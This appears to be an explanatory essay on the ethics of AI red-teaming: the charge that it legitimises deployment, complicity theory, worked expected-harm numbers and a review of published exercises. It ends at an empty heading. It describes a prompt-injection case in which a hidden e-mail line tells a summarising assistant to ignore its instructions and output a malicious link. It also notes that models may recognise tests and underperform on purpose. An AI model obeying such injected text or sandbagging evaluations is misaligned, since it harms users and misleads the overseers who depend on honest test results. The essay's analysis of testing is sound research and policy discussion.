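# The ethics of AI red-teaming and the charge that it legitimises deployment

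## What AI red-teaming is and what its critics object to

AI red-teaming means trying to make an AI system behave harmfully or unsafely in order to find its faults. Testers might look for abusive text, leaks of private data, or an AI agent that strays outside its task. They usually do this before the company that trained the system releases it to customers or the public.

Few people object to finding faults, but critics argue that testing also lends credibility to systems that developers should not release, or should not release on their own terms. Some think it does so whatever the tests find.

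### From war games to chatbots

The term "red-teaming" comes from military exercises, though accounts differ on the origin of the colour. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the Cold War, when the US military had some of its own people play the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, using teams that attacked classified systems to find their weaknesses.

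In computer security, a red team often arrives unannounced, partly to test whether the defenders notice. It may break into a building or trick an employee as well as attack the network. A penetration test, by contrast, has a fixed scope, and the defenders usually know about it.

Few AI researchers knew the term "red-teaming" when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Within a year, more than 2,000 volunteers had attacked chatbots at DEF CON, a hacker conference. President Biden had also signed an executive order (since rescinded) that defined AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find an AI system's weak points, often in collaboration with the developer. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that the definition left open who should take part and what should happen to the findings.

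In *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, a practitioner who built automated testing tools at the company Giskard notes that the official definition of AI red-teaming describes something closer to a penetration test than to a red team. The practitioner accepts the borrowed term but objects to its use for shallow work, where someone runs a stock set of hostile prompts and collects the outputs.

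Majumdar and colleagues' deeper complaint is that the meaning of red-teaming has drifted. Red teams once helped decide whether a project should go ahead at all, and could ask whether anyone needed it. AI companies mostly use them to test something they have already built. A team that receives a finished model can report how it fails, but nobody has asked the team whether the model should exist.

### One fault, from discovery to retest

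*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's in-house red team and illustrates it with an assistant that summarises a user's e-mail. A scammer sends the user a message with a hidden line instructing the assistant to ignore its instructions and output a malicious link. Language models often fail to distinguish the operator's instructions from the text they are processing, so the link may appear in the summary.

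A tester tries this on a dummy inbox, sees the link appear and writes up the steps. At Microsoft, the red team's job ends there, and the product team has to design the fix. Suppose that team removes all links from summaries except those to approved sites. The tester then resends the original message, tries variants, such as the same instruction in another language, and sends ordinary mail to check that the fix doesn't garble legitimate newsletters.

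Majumdar and colleagues write that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" without this loop of tracking problems, fixing them and checking the fixes. Outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone completed these steps. Gillespie and colleagues, who draw most of their examples from large developers, say it is unclear how many of the problems red teams identify have been mitigated.

### Who does the testing

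*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, places testing on a scale of increasing independence, from first-party (in-house) to second-party (contracted) to third-party (independent). The scale is useful but a little coarse, because it doesn't distinguish between the powers to choose the testers, pay them and control what they publish.

| Tester | Who chooses them | Who pays | Who decides on publication |
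|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Contracted experts | Developer | Developer, sometimes in credits or prestige | Developer |
| Crowdworkers | Developer or its vendor | Developer | Developer |
| Volunteers at public events | Organisers | Usually nobody | Organisers, on terms they negotiate with developers |
| Non-profit evaluators | Developer, by granting access | Mostly philanthropic donors | Evaluator, within confidentiality terms |
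| Government institutes | Government, where the developer grants access | Taxpayers | Institute, within its agreement with the developer |

Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018, and the team had examined more than 100 products by October 2024. In-house red-teamers have secure jobs, but Gillespie and colleagues note that they may be unable to refuse an assignment, and that non-disclosure agreements may stop them from raising concerns in public. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic recruited several hundred crowdworkers for an early study and told them to make its chatbot behave badly.

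Outside evaluators are organisations that test a developer's systems but are not owned or governed by that developer. The non-profits that come up most often in this dispute are METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research, and the best-known government body is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Outside evaluators need the developer's permission to access an unreleased model, and the terms vary a good deal. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that a non-disclosure agreement left her team without formal authority to alert anyone during its early work. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, an agreement of November 2026 allows OpenAI to ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

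### Training, internal deployment, release

Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that most testing still happens inside the companies, which test their own models throughout training and so have time to change the safeguards. Outside evaluators have tended to come in at the end. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that they often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

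SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to have five business days with the Astra model and got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard on the minimum conditions for outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

A developer's own staff and software agents often start using a model well before its release, which is known as internal deployment. A test in the last fortnight before launch comes too late to prevent any harm the model has already done through this use. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with four outside evaluators respond to this problem, since the initial assessments concern models "during training and internal use".

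The public mostly sees the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, its risks and the tests. NPR found that system cards can give little detail about how testers reached their results. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, called transparency "quite poor overall".

### The objection, claim by claim

The legitimation objection says that testing makes a system's release easier to justify, whatever the tests find. Spelled out, it needs four claims.

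1. The developer announces that testers examined the system.
2. The announcement reassures the public, governments or investors.
3. The reassurance eases release, or weakens the case for regulation.
4. The testers knew this and contributed anyway.

Hardly anyone disputes that companies publicise red-teaming when they launch a product. Gillespie and colleagues point to the launch page for OpenAI's video generator Sora, which featured red-teaming prominently. Reviews of published practice can establish how common such announcements are and how much detail they include.

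The claim that red-teaming reassures people is harder to establish. Gillespie and colleagues assert that it eases the fears of the public, governments and financial backers, but they describe their essay as a set of observations and report no measurements of those fears. Feffer and colleagues similarly conclude, from documents and public comments, that talk of red-teaming serves more to reassure regulators than to offer a concrete solution. Experiments that show people test results and then measure their trust would provide direct evidence.

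In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR says that companies implicitly rely on low test scores to justify safety, which may be how reassurance leads to release. The reasoning is that a model that fails a biology quiz can hardly help anyone build a weapon. By the same reasoning, a high score ought to be an obstacle to release, so the relevant evidence is case reports of what developers did when testers brought bad news. Laws, standards and voluntary accords bear on the claim that reassurance weakens regulation. *The AI Eval Political Economy*, by Leicht, suggests that regulation could be weakened even without reassurance, because opponents of safety laws can point to the funding and personal ties between the laws' advocates and the evaluation organisations that stand to benefit.

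Critics who say the testers knowingly contributed are accusing them of complicity, meaning moral responsibility for helping with a wrong that someone else commits. Testers' own accounts can show what they knew and expected, but whether that makes them blameworthy is a moral question that no experiment will settle.

The legitimation objection is easy to confuse with the charge of "security theatre", a show of protection that protects little. Better tests would resolve the charge of theatre but not the legitimation objection. They might make that problem worse, since a credible test presumably reassures people more than a weak one.

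### Who objects, and to what

Some critics care mainly about present harms, labour and corporate power. Gillespie and colleagues ask whose values decide what counts as harmful, and compare testers to the social-media moderators whose trauma went unnoticed for years. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red-teaming, lists reasons why in-house teams miss things, such as favouring the developer's categories of harm or lacking diversity. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), testing also drifts towards risks that are easy to measure, that regulators want covered or that have already caused a scandal. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", and argues that many outside evaluators belong to a network that grew with funding from effective altruism,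 a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in those predictions.

People who think frontier development should slow or stop attack the same organisations from the opposite side. In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI, complains that evaluators hardly mention extinction at all. The main argument there concerns the burden of proof. Developers ought to show that their research will not kill everyone; evaluators instead let them carry on until somebody demonstrates a danger. The adviser quotes AISI's own statement that its goal "is not to designate any system as 'safe'", which makes it odd to treat a quiet test result as permission. Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, put the accusation most bluntly in Henshall (2024), in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*: METR and others could be complicit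 in "safetywashing", the presentation of work as safety progress when it does little to reduce risk. (*Safetywashing* (2024) uses the word more narrowly, for gains in capability that someone misrepresents as gains in safety.)

Other critics are testers, or researchers close to them, who accept the work but object to its terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators inside OpenAI have narrow access and cannot read the staff's internal messages. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) asks for access to the inner workings of models, because they increasingly distinguish a test from real use and adjust their behaviour. These critics want more testing, done properly. Their position implies that a test on good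 terms would deserve the credibility it confers, which the people who want a halt deny.

### The case for testing

The plainest defence is that the faults are there whether or not anyone looks. A scammer will try the hidden line in the e-mail sooner or later, and it is better for a tester to get there first. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not claim that this makes a product safe; one of their eight lessons is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. Outsiders add specialised knowledge and ways of probing that the developer's staff did not think of. The idea is popular in the field: in a survey by Schuett and colleagues, which Feffer and colleagues cite, 98% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. (That is a measure of opinion, of course, and no evidence that the tests work.)

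Published tests can also alarm people instead of reassuring them. Boise State Public Radio credits outside evaluators with raising public awareness of AI's risks, and describes how a recent report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own model development prompted worry about AI that builds more powerful AI. When a finding does reassure people, it may be correct, in which case the public is better off knowing it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal.

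In reply to Leahy, Barnes agrees that the best course would be to stop building ever-larger models until people understand the risks better. But nobody has stopped, and she argues that METR's work improves matters in the meantime. She also argues that a company with a flawed public testing plan is better than one with none, because others can press it to improve the plan. METR has also tried to limit how much credit developers can take from its work. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it says that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. The disclaimer helps only with readers who see it, but it counts against the idea that METR sells its approval.

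Defenders replying to *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argue that evaluations help regulation, because lawmakers struggle to require tests that nobody knows how to run, so somebody has to develop the tests first. One commenter draws a comparison with United States drug law, which did not require manufacturers to prove both efficacy and safety until 1962, after a public disaster and decades of weaker rules. The same commenter denies that evaluators shifted the burden of proof, arguing that in common-law countries it already rests on whoever wants a new law.

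The adviser's post also says that the regulation evaluators' plans depend on does not exist. The commenter replies by listing existing AI laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Those laws are real, but NPR reports that none yet makes third-party evaluation mandatory, and that the EU act only recommends it for large developers. The groundwork defence therefore depends on legislation that does not yet exist, and Barnes herself told Henshall in 2024 that it would be better if governments required developers to give evaluators access.

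## The moral arguments for and against testing systems one thinks should not be released

No law yet requires outside testing, so people who think a developer should not release a model are free to refuse to test it. Refusing may leave the model's faults hidden, while testing helps to remove them but may also help the developer sell the model. Only testers who believe the release would be wrong face this dilemma, since for the others testing is a routine safety check.

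### Arguments for refusing

Gillespie and colleagues write that developers present red-teaming as proof of their public responsibility, and that regulators count on it to keep AI from harming people. One could argue from this that testers should refuse, because public fear holds back a system's release and a tester who calms people removes that restraint. But if testers find the faults and the developer repairs them, people ought to be less afraid. The objection works only where people are reassured more than the repairs justify, and it would take experiments to show how often that happens.

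Gillespie and colleagues also describe a commercial incentive. Business customers want chatbots that don't invent facts, and the first company to "tame" its products could capture the market. A tester who makes a model more reliable therefore makes it easier to sell, even if nobody is deceived. Still, Gillespie and colleagues conclude that computer scientists and social scientists should study red-teaming together, not that anyone should stop doing it.

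The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, objects that audits replace the question of whether to build a system with the question of how to fix it. Its essay *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) is about AI audits in general, but the objection also applies to red-teaming. The essay quotes Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who ask, "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?" For example, a test might show that a system police use to recognise faces in a crowd misidentifies one group more often than others, and the vendor might fix that. The police could then track everybody equally well, but nobody would have settled whether they should be tracking crowds.

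AI Now thinks this suits the industry. Companies can absorb a duty to inspect and document as a cost of doing business, but not a flat prohibition. At a 2022 US House hearing, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce called prescriptive regulation premature and supported voluntary frameworks instead. That is good evidence of what the lobbyists wanted, but not that they got it because of audits. The essay also describes checks that served accountability well. Australia's competition regulator, for example, examined the travel website Trivago's algorithms against a clear legal standard.

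Khlaaf and West (2025) complain in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI has few standards of that kind. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that technologists should estimate how large a risk is, and that in a democracy others should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit that engineers can test a design against, about 100 deaths a year per million people, which is roughly the risk that people accept in routine living.

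Nobody has agreed on how safe an AI system must be, and Khlaaf and West argue that developers and AI safety organisations have set their own limits. A red team might report that it found twelve ways round a model's safeguards and that the developer closed ten of them. Without an agreed limit, readers can't tell from these results whether the model is now safe enough. Khlaaf and West fear that officials will approve systems with only "a veneer of safety".

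The paper is mainly about military and other safety-critical uses, and a death rate is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. It also proposes more demanding testing as the remedy, for a specific use and against an agreed limit. Its argument counts against using a red team in place of an approval process, but much less against joining a red team.

In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, describes an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, which spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. He argues that organisations reshape themselves so that auditors can check them. A summary of his research for the REF, Britain's official assessment of university research, gives the example of value-for-money audits, which were supposed to examine whether policies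 worked but in practice focused on costs and measurable outputs. The same could happen at a developer that built its safety work around whatever a red team can score, then treated a good score as the end of its duty to the public.

In a 1994 article for The Independent, Power wrote that audits, "and often very demanding ones", are needed, but complained that Britain had let a narrow kind of audit displace other kinds of accountability. I think the comparison with AI is weakest here, because AI has few other kinds of accountability for red-teaming to displace.

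British hospitals and universities were accountable to the public in other ways before they were audited, but AI developers were accountable to hardly anyone, so tests may be adding accountability without displacing much that already existed.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes the technical case against relying on tests. If a model completes a dangerous task, evaluators know it can do at least that much, but if it fails, they know only that their method didn't bring the ability out. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one common type of flaw. Researchers on Google's Project Naptime then put better supporting software around the same model, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when they allowed it several.

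Anyone who had taken the 5% as an upper limit would have been badly wrong. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might recognise a test and underperform on purpose. Evaluators can set traps in which a model appears able to do harm unobserved, but a model that does no harm may have recognised the trap.

A test that finds no problems cannot show that a system is safe, but that doesn't mean people should stop testing. Barnett and Thiergart want evaluations to continue, but object to treating the results as a guarantee. Their objection is a problem for testers who expect the developer to treat the results that way, and much less of a problem for testers who can prevent the developer from doing so.

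### Arguments for testing anyway

The usual defence of testing is that the developer will release the model whatever the testers do, so testing may prevent some harm and refusing would prevent none. This reasoning holds if the prediction is right, but testers have a motive to believe it because it lets them carry on with interesting work. A missing test report might also affect when the developer releases the model, to whom and with which safeguards, even if it doesn't prevent release. And developers would find it hard to explain to customers why every credible evaluator had refused, even if a single refusal could pass unnoticed.

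Defenders also say findings prevent harm. For that to be true, testers have to find a real fault, the developer has to fix it, and the fix has to hold. Khlaaf and West doubt the last step, because the safeguards that come out of red-teaming have repeatedly proved brittle. Brittle safeguards still have some value, though. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, if not a hostile state's specialists, so a fix might stop amateurs even if it doesn't stop those specialists.

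Another argument for testing is that critics and regulators need evidence. AI Now concedes that third-party audits have played a pivotal role in campaigns against AI-related harms. Its examples include Gender Shades, a project that exposed bias in commercial AI products, and the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of predictive policing. But the journalists and researchers who did this work had no contract with the companies. They didn't need to promise anything in return for access, and the companies could hardly present the results as an endorsement.

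Only the developer can give testers access to an unreleased model, so the argument from evidence is only as strong as the tester's freedom to publish. A separate objection is that audits leave under-resourced third parties to police multibillion-dollar companies, as Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argued when commenting on US senator Chuck Schumer's early efforts to regulate AI.

Finally, testers say that if they refuse, someone less careful will do the work. Sometimes they mean this as an excuse, reasoning that nobody can blame them for agreeing because refusing would change nothing. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, a paper on harm-reduction services for drug users, includes a case that shows the flaw in this excuse. Red sells Pat a gun, and Pat commits a murder with it. Pat could have got a gun from someone else, but Red is still complicit because Red supplied this one. If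 the existence of other sellers excused Red, it would excuse the other sellers too.

"I would do it better" is a more respectable claim. Taking the job prevents harm if the replacement would be much worse, but not if they would be just as careful. However, a tester who is much better than the replacement probably also has a better reputation, which the developer would want to mention when it announces the release. Testers who say their skill is irreplaceable therefore can't easily deny that their name makes a difference too.

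### What complicity means

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin developed a detailed account of complicity. Hugo Slim's review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, describes the incident that prompted their book. After a medical talk in a war-torn country, a young soldier asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when he raped. She said yes, and afterwards wondered whether her answer had made her complicit. Testing software is far less terrible, but it raises the same problem of limiting the damage from something one thinks should not happen.

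Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who commit the wrong together are more than complicit, since each is fully responsible for it. Someone who associates with wrongdoers is not complicit if their involvement has no causal effect.

The threshold is low. According to Lepora and Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), a person is complicit if three things hold:

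- the contribution is neither involuntary nor accidental;
- the person knows that it contributes, or is culpably ignorant of this;
- the person knows that the other's act is wrong, or is culpably ignorant of this.

A person can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's aims. A householder who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. Meeting the threshold for complicity means only that someone has "a case to answer", and they may have a good answer.

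How much blame the person deserves is a further matter. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, gives their formula:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is responsibility, which depends on how freely people acted and how much they knew. B is the badness of the wrong, C is the size of their contribution, and S is how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has an R of zero and so deserves no blame. People who did not share the wrongdoer's purpose at all can still deserve a lot of blame, even though their S is zero. These factors have no units of measurement, and Slim finds the framework "a bit clunky", but it works well as a checklist.

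C depends on several things, including how close the help is to the wrong, whether the helper can undo it, and how essential the help is. Help is essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any similar situation. It is potentially essential if the wrong could not happen without it on some possible paths but could on others. A back-up assassin is potentially essential, because the first assassin might have missed.

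### An employee, an outside evaluator and a volunteer

Testers who oppose a release don't share the developer's purpose, so S is about zero and any blame has to come from the first half of the formula. Testers who innocently believe the release is harmless escape that blame because they don't know of any wrong, but testers who see the danger don't. The uncomfortable result is that testers' work becomes harder to justify as they become more convinced by the critics.

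Employees are close to the release and may help to plan it. They may be unable to refuse an assignment, which lowers R, though not to zero, because under Lepora and Goodin's framework an engineer is still complicit even if the employer threatens dismissal. But an employee's name reassures hardly anyone, because people expect a company to check its own products. Employees mainly contribute by making the model work better. If they also want the launch to succeed, perhaps because they hold shares, S is no longer zero.

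Outside evaluators can turn the work down more easily than employees can, and they know the field too well to claim ignorance. They also supply outside credibility, which a developer can't produce for itself. That contribution may be essential if a government or a large customer insists on an outside test, but it is at most potentially essential if the developer would release the model on the basis of its own tests. Evaluators can partly undo the contribution by correcting a misleading announcement, unless they have signed an agreement that stops them. The legitimation objection therefore often applies more strongly to them than to employees, even though they have less to do with building the model.

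An unpaid volunteer acts freely but contributes very little. If one of the 2,000 people who attacked chatbots at DEF CON had stayed at home, nothing would have changed. The size of the crowd might well impress people, but the organisers are more responsible for that than any single participant. Volunteers may also know little about what a company will do with their findings. They could ask, and if they don't, their ignorance may be partly their own fault.

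*An ethical defense of safer supply* draws on the philosopher Gregory Mellema, who distinguishes enabling a harm (supplying a key ingredient), facilitating it (making it more likely) and condoning it (endorsing it, openly or by implication). When METR says that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, it answers the charge of condoning their release. It may still have facilitated a release if readers saw its name and skipped the disclaimer.

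None of this makes testing wrong on balance. Lepora and Goodin say that complicity "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation", as when an aid agency supplies a warlord because people would otherwise starve. They insist only that the lesser evil is still an evil, and that good intentions don't change that. *The Protection of Civilians and ethics of humanitarian governance* observes that arguments over whether humanitarian work is complicity or necessary compromise often rest on a disagreement about what would happen if nobody acted. The same is true of arguments over testing, and simple arithmetic makes the disagreement easier to see.

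### An example with invented numbers

Let q0 be the chance that the developer releases the model if it is not tested, and h0 the harm if it is released. Let q1 and h1 be the same quantities if the model is tested. Testing lowers expected harm only if q1 × h1 is less than q0 × h0.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model would do 100 units of harm if released untested and 70 if tested and repaired first. If the chance of release without testing is 0.6, the expected harm is 60. Whether testing reduces expected harm then depends on how much it raises the chance of release.

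| Chance of release with testing | Expected harm with testing | Difference from 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 42 | 18 lower |
| 0.8 | 56 | 4 lower |
| 0.86 | about 60 | about equal |
| 0.9 | 63 | 3 higher |
| 1.0 | 70 | 10 higher |

The break-even point is 60 divided by 70, or about 0.86. Now suppose the developer was almost certain to release the model anyway, with q0 at 0.95. Expected harm is 95 without testing, but only 70 even if the tested model is certain to be released, so testing reduces expected harm however much it raises the chance of release. With these values for harm, the same holds whenever q0 is above 0.7, so "they'll release it anyway" is a strong argument when it is accurate.

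Weak tests are harder to justify. If testing reduces the harm only from 100 to 90, and q0 is again 0.6, the break-even point drops to about 0.67. A rise of about seven percentage points in the chance of release then cancels the benefit. A superficial red-team exercise with a good press release could easily cause a larger rise, which would make it worse than no testing.

### What the sum leaves out

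Timing matters as well as probability. Take the case where testing raises the chance of release to 0.8, and suppose the harm figures assume 24 months of use. If reassurance brings the launch forward by six months and the retirement date stays the same, the model does harm for 30 months. The 70 becomes 87.5, and expected harm is 70, which is worse than not testing. (Testing can also delay a launch, and then the correction runs the other way.)

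The sum also covers only one model, although testing it may affect the rules for all models. Testing at a q1 of 0.8 prevents just 4 units of harm. Suppose the tests also make a new law five percentage points less likely, and the law would have prevented 100 units of harm across the industry. That adds 5 units of expected harm, which is more than testing prevents. Alarming results might make the law more likely, in which case the sum understates the benefit of testing.

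A single figure for q1 also leaves out the possibility that tests stop a release. Suppose one round of testing in five finds something so bad that the developer abandons the release, and otherwise the developer goes ahead 90% of the time. The overall chance of release is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, and expected harm is about 50. Expected harm would probably be lower still in practice, since the abandoned models would tend to be the worst ones. A lot therefore depends on whether developers ever abandon a release because of what testers tell them.

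Some people would reject the whole calculation because they hold that taking part in a wrong is itself wrong, whatever the consequences. People in medicine have long argued about this. *Conscientious objection in euthanasia and assisted suicide*, a systematic review, found that 32 of the 58 articles it covered discussed complicity, some even in connection with referring a patient to another doctor. Several articles described acting against one's conscience as self-betrayal.

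That gives a tester a reason to refuse that holds regardless of the expected harm. It is less convincing as a demand that other testers refuse, since they may conscientiously disagree. Refusing can also leave third parties without protection that the test might have given them, and they had no say in the decision. Lepora and Goodin would still give the objection weight, because they hold that contributing to a wrong always counts against an action, though other things can outweigh it.

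### Leaving, protesting and setting terms

Testers who refuse to assess a system may achieve more by doing so publicly. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never audit Facebook, because its harms were too diffuse and intractable for any audit template. Testers who refuse publicly, as she did, withhold a respected name and tell people why. If they refuse quietly, the contract may just go to the next firm. Employees who resign also can no longer see what the company builds next, and confidentiality agreements may prevent them from explaining why they left.

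Testers can stay and protest instead, by arguing for a delay or refusing to sign off on a result. This works only while managers are willing to listen and the team still exists. AI Now notes that Twitter's ethics and accountability team did not survive Elon Musk's takeover, and that Microsoft laid off its entire AI ethics and society team in March 2023. The company can also point to its internal critics as evidence that it takes the problem seriously. If testers never speak up, their silence may itself contribute to wrongdoing. In Lepora and Goodin's framework, looking the other way is complicity once wrongdoers can count on it and are encouraged by it.

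Testers can also set conditions for cooperating, and the invented sum can help them choose which ones. Full access should help them find more faults, which lowers h1. A right to publish bad results makes it harder for the developer to present a worrying test as reassuring, which holds down q1. Barnett and Thiergart propose that third parties test first, then the developer, and that the third parties then review the developer's work and follow up. They also want developers to commit in advance to halting when a model crosses a conservative red line, and want trusted outsiders to be able to verify that they have halted.

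It is important to negotiate in advance, because a tester who waits for a bad result has already handed over the work. Barnett and Thiergart expect that after such a result there will be pressure to find a quick, incomplete fix, or to argue that the science of evaluation is too immature to justify a halt.

Setting conditions for testing works only if the tester is willing to refuse when they aren't met. Evaluators who need access to the next model to stay in business can't easily threaten to refuse, and a developer may be able to find someone less demanding. Common minimum terms such as AEF-1 could help, provided that the most respected evaluators all insist on them. Good terms still won't satisfy people who think the release would be wrong however well the model is tested. They may reasonably decide to help anyway, but they should then publicly oppose the release, so that the developer can't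 use their work to suggest that they support it.

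## What reviews of published red-teaming exercises found

How much good testing does depends partly on whether developers repair the faults it finds and whether they ever abandon a release. Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied the public record of red-teaming in 2024. They were writing about the first wave of chatbots, so parts of their review are out of date. Their main obstacle remains, because developers still choose what to publish. In another version of their essay, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), Gillespie and colleagues write that the public "knows precious little about how this work is conducted".

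### Six exercises

Feffer and colleagues searched for company reports and news stories about red-teaming and chose six exercises. Microsoft tested Bing Chat, OpenAI tested GPT-4, DeepMind tested a language model called Gopher, and Anthropic tested two versions of Claude. The sixth was the public event at DEF CON in 2023. For each exercise, Feffer and colleagues recorded who the testers were, what access and time they had, what they attacked and when, which risks they looked for, and what resulted from the findings.

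The exercises had little in common. One of the Claude tests looked for risks to national security, while most of the others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Four exercises had a single round, while Microsoft and OpenAI ran several rounds and used early results to decide what to examine next. The testers and their working conditions differed just as much.

| Testers | Time | Access to the model | Likely gap |
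|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked experts | Open-ended | Usually the ordinary programming interface, sometimes a version without safeguards | Risks outside the chosen experts' fields |
| Crowdworkers and event visitors | About 30 to 50 minutes a task | Programming interface only | Anything slow or difficult to attack |
| Other language models | As much as the computing budget allows | Usually the model's full parameters | Harms missing from the data behind the scoring software |

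Some crowdworkers who were short of time kept returning to one kind of harmful output because it was easy to produce. By contrast, developers in two of the cases reported red-teaming for six or seven months before release.

Developers shared specific examples of bad behaviour in only three of the six exercises. Anthropic shared the most, releasing all 38,961 attacks from one of its studies. Elsewhere, the testers thought the details too sensitive to publish. That is a fair reason when the subject is national security, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the work. No developer gave the full cost of an exercise, although publishing it would help other organisations plan their own tests without helping anyone attack a model.

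### No abandoned releases

All six exercises turned up harmful or risky behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. This is weak evidence for critics of testing, because Feffer and colleagues found their cases through published reports and news stories. A developer that quietly dropped a model after a bad test would have had no launch to publicise and no system card to write, so they would probably have missed the case.

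Six rounds is also a small sample. If one round of testing in five ended with an abandoned release, there would still be about a 26% chance (0.8^6) of seeing none in six rounds. The result is what one would expect if tests never stop a release, but it also wouldn't be very surprising if tests sometimes did.

Fixes were even harder to trace. Developers mentioned various fixes but often gave no specifics for publicly available models, and they had no standard way to report whether a fix had worked. Outside researchers had told OpenAI and Anthropic about ways around their safeguards, but the weaknesses had mostly persisted.

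Feffer and colleagues give one partial exception. A group of researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal text from its training data. They told OpenAI, then published their paper 90 days later. OpenAI made the attack less likely to succeed only after the paper came out. It also changed its terms of use to forbid such attacks. Such a rule deters researchers more than criminals, because researchers tend to obey rules.

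### The research papers

The review also covers 104 research papers. Feffer and colleagues found them mainly by searching five academic databases for "red-teaming" and "jailbreak" (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) and by following references. Researchers used AI to write attacks or judge the results in 42 of the papers, and did everything by hand in only 20.

They also sorted the papers by kind of risk. Sixty-nine covered only outputs that people disagree about, such as hate speech or violent images, and 19 covered only outputs that nobody wants from a working system, such as leaked private data or phishing material. Fourteen covered both kinds and two covered neither.

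Feffer and colleagues think this balance is wrong because work on contested harms can make models refuse innocent requests, such as a question about where to buy a can of Coke, and takes attention away from harms that everyone recognises. One could reply that contested harms need more study because people disagree about them. The papers are a poor guide to what developers do before a launch, since many of the researchers were only studying attacks. The variety among the papers is better evidence of how loosely people use the word "red-teaming" than of the quality of anyone's tests.

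### "Security theater" and a concession

The argument for calling this theatre is roughly that each exercise covers a limited set of risks, so it can't show that the whole model is safe, and that nobody has settled what a red team must do, what it must report or who must act on the report. A developer can therefore announce that it red-teamed a model without saying what the testers found or what it fixed. Feffer and colleagues warn that this could reduce red-teaming to an "approval-stamping process".

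They criticise what people claim for red-teaming, and their criticism would stand even if every red team did excellent work in private. They say that gestures towards red-teaming "as a panacea for every possible risk verge on security theater", but allow in the same sentence that companies may be using red-teaming and other methods effectively "behind closed doors". They also report that in every case red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seem to have missed.

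Their claim that talk of red-teaming mainly calms regulators is less well supported. Part of the evidence comes from public comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had asked for advice on red-teaming guidelines. Google wanted NIST to require or recommend outside red-teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible". It also thought developers need not publish many of the flaws they find, unless users have to act or someone has already exploited the flaw to harm them. Mozilla and other civil society groups asked for independent testing. Small companies often used their comments to advertise their products.

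Google also complained that people use "red-teaming" as a "catch-all", which is close to the reviewers' own criticism. The comments are good evidence that some large companies wanted flexible rules, but they don't show whether any regulator felt reassured.

### Questions for a red team

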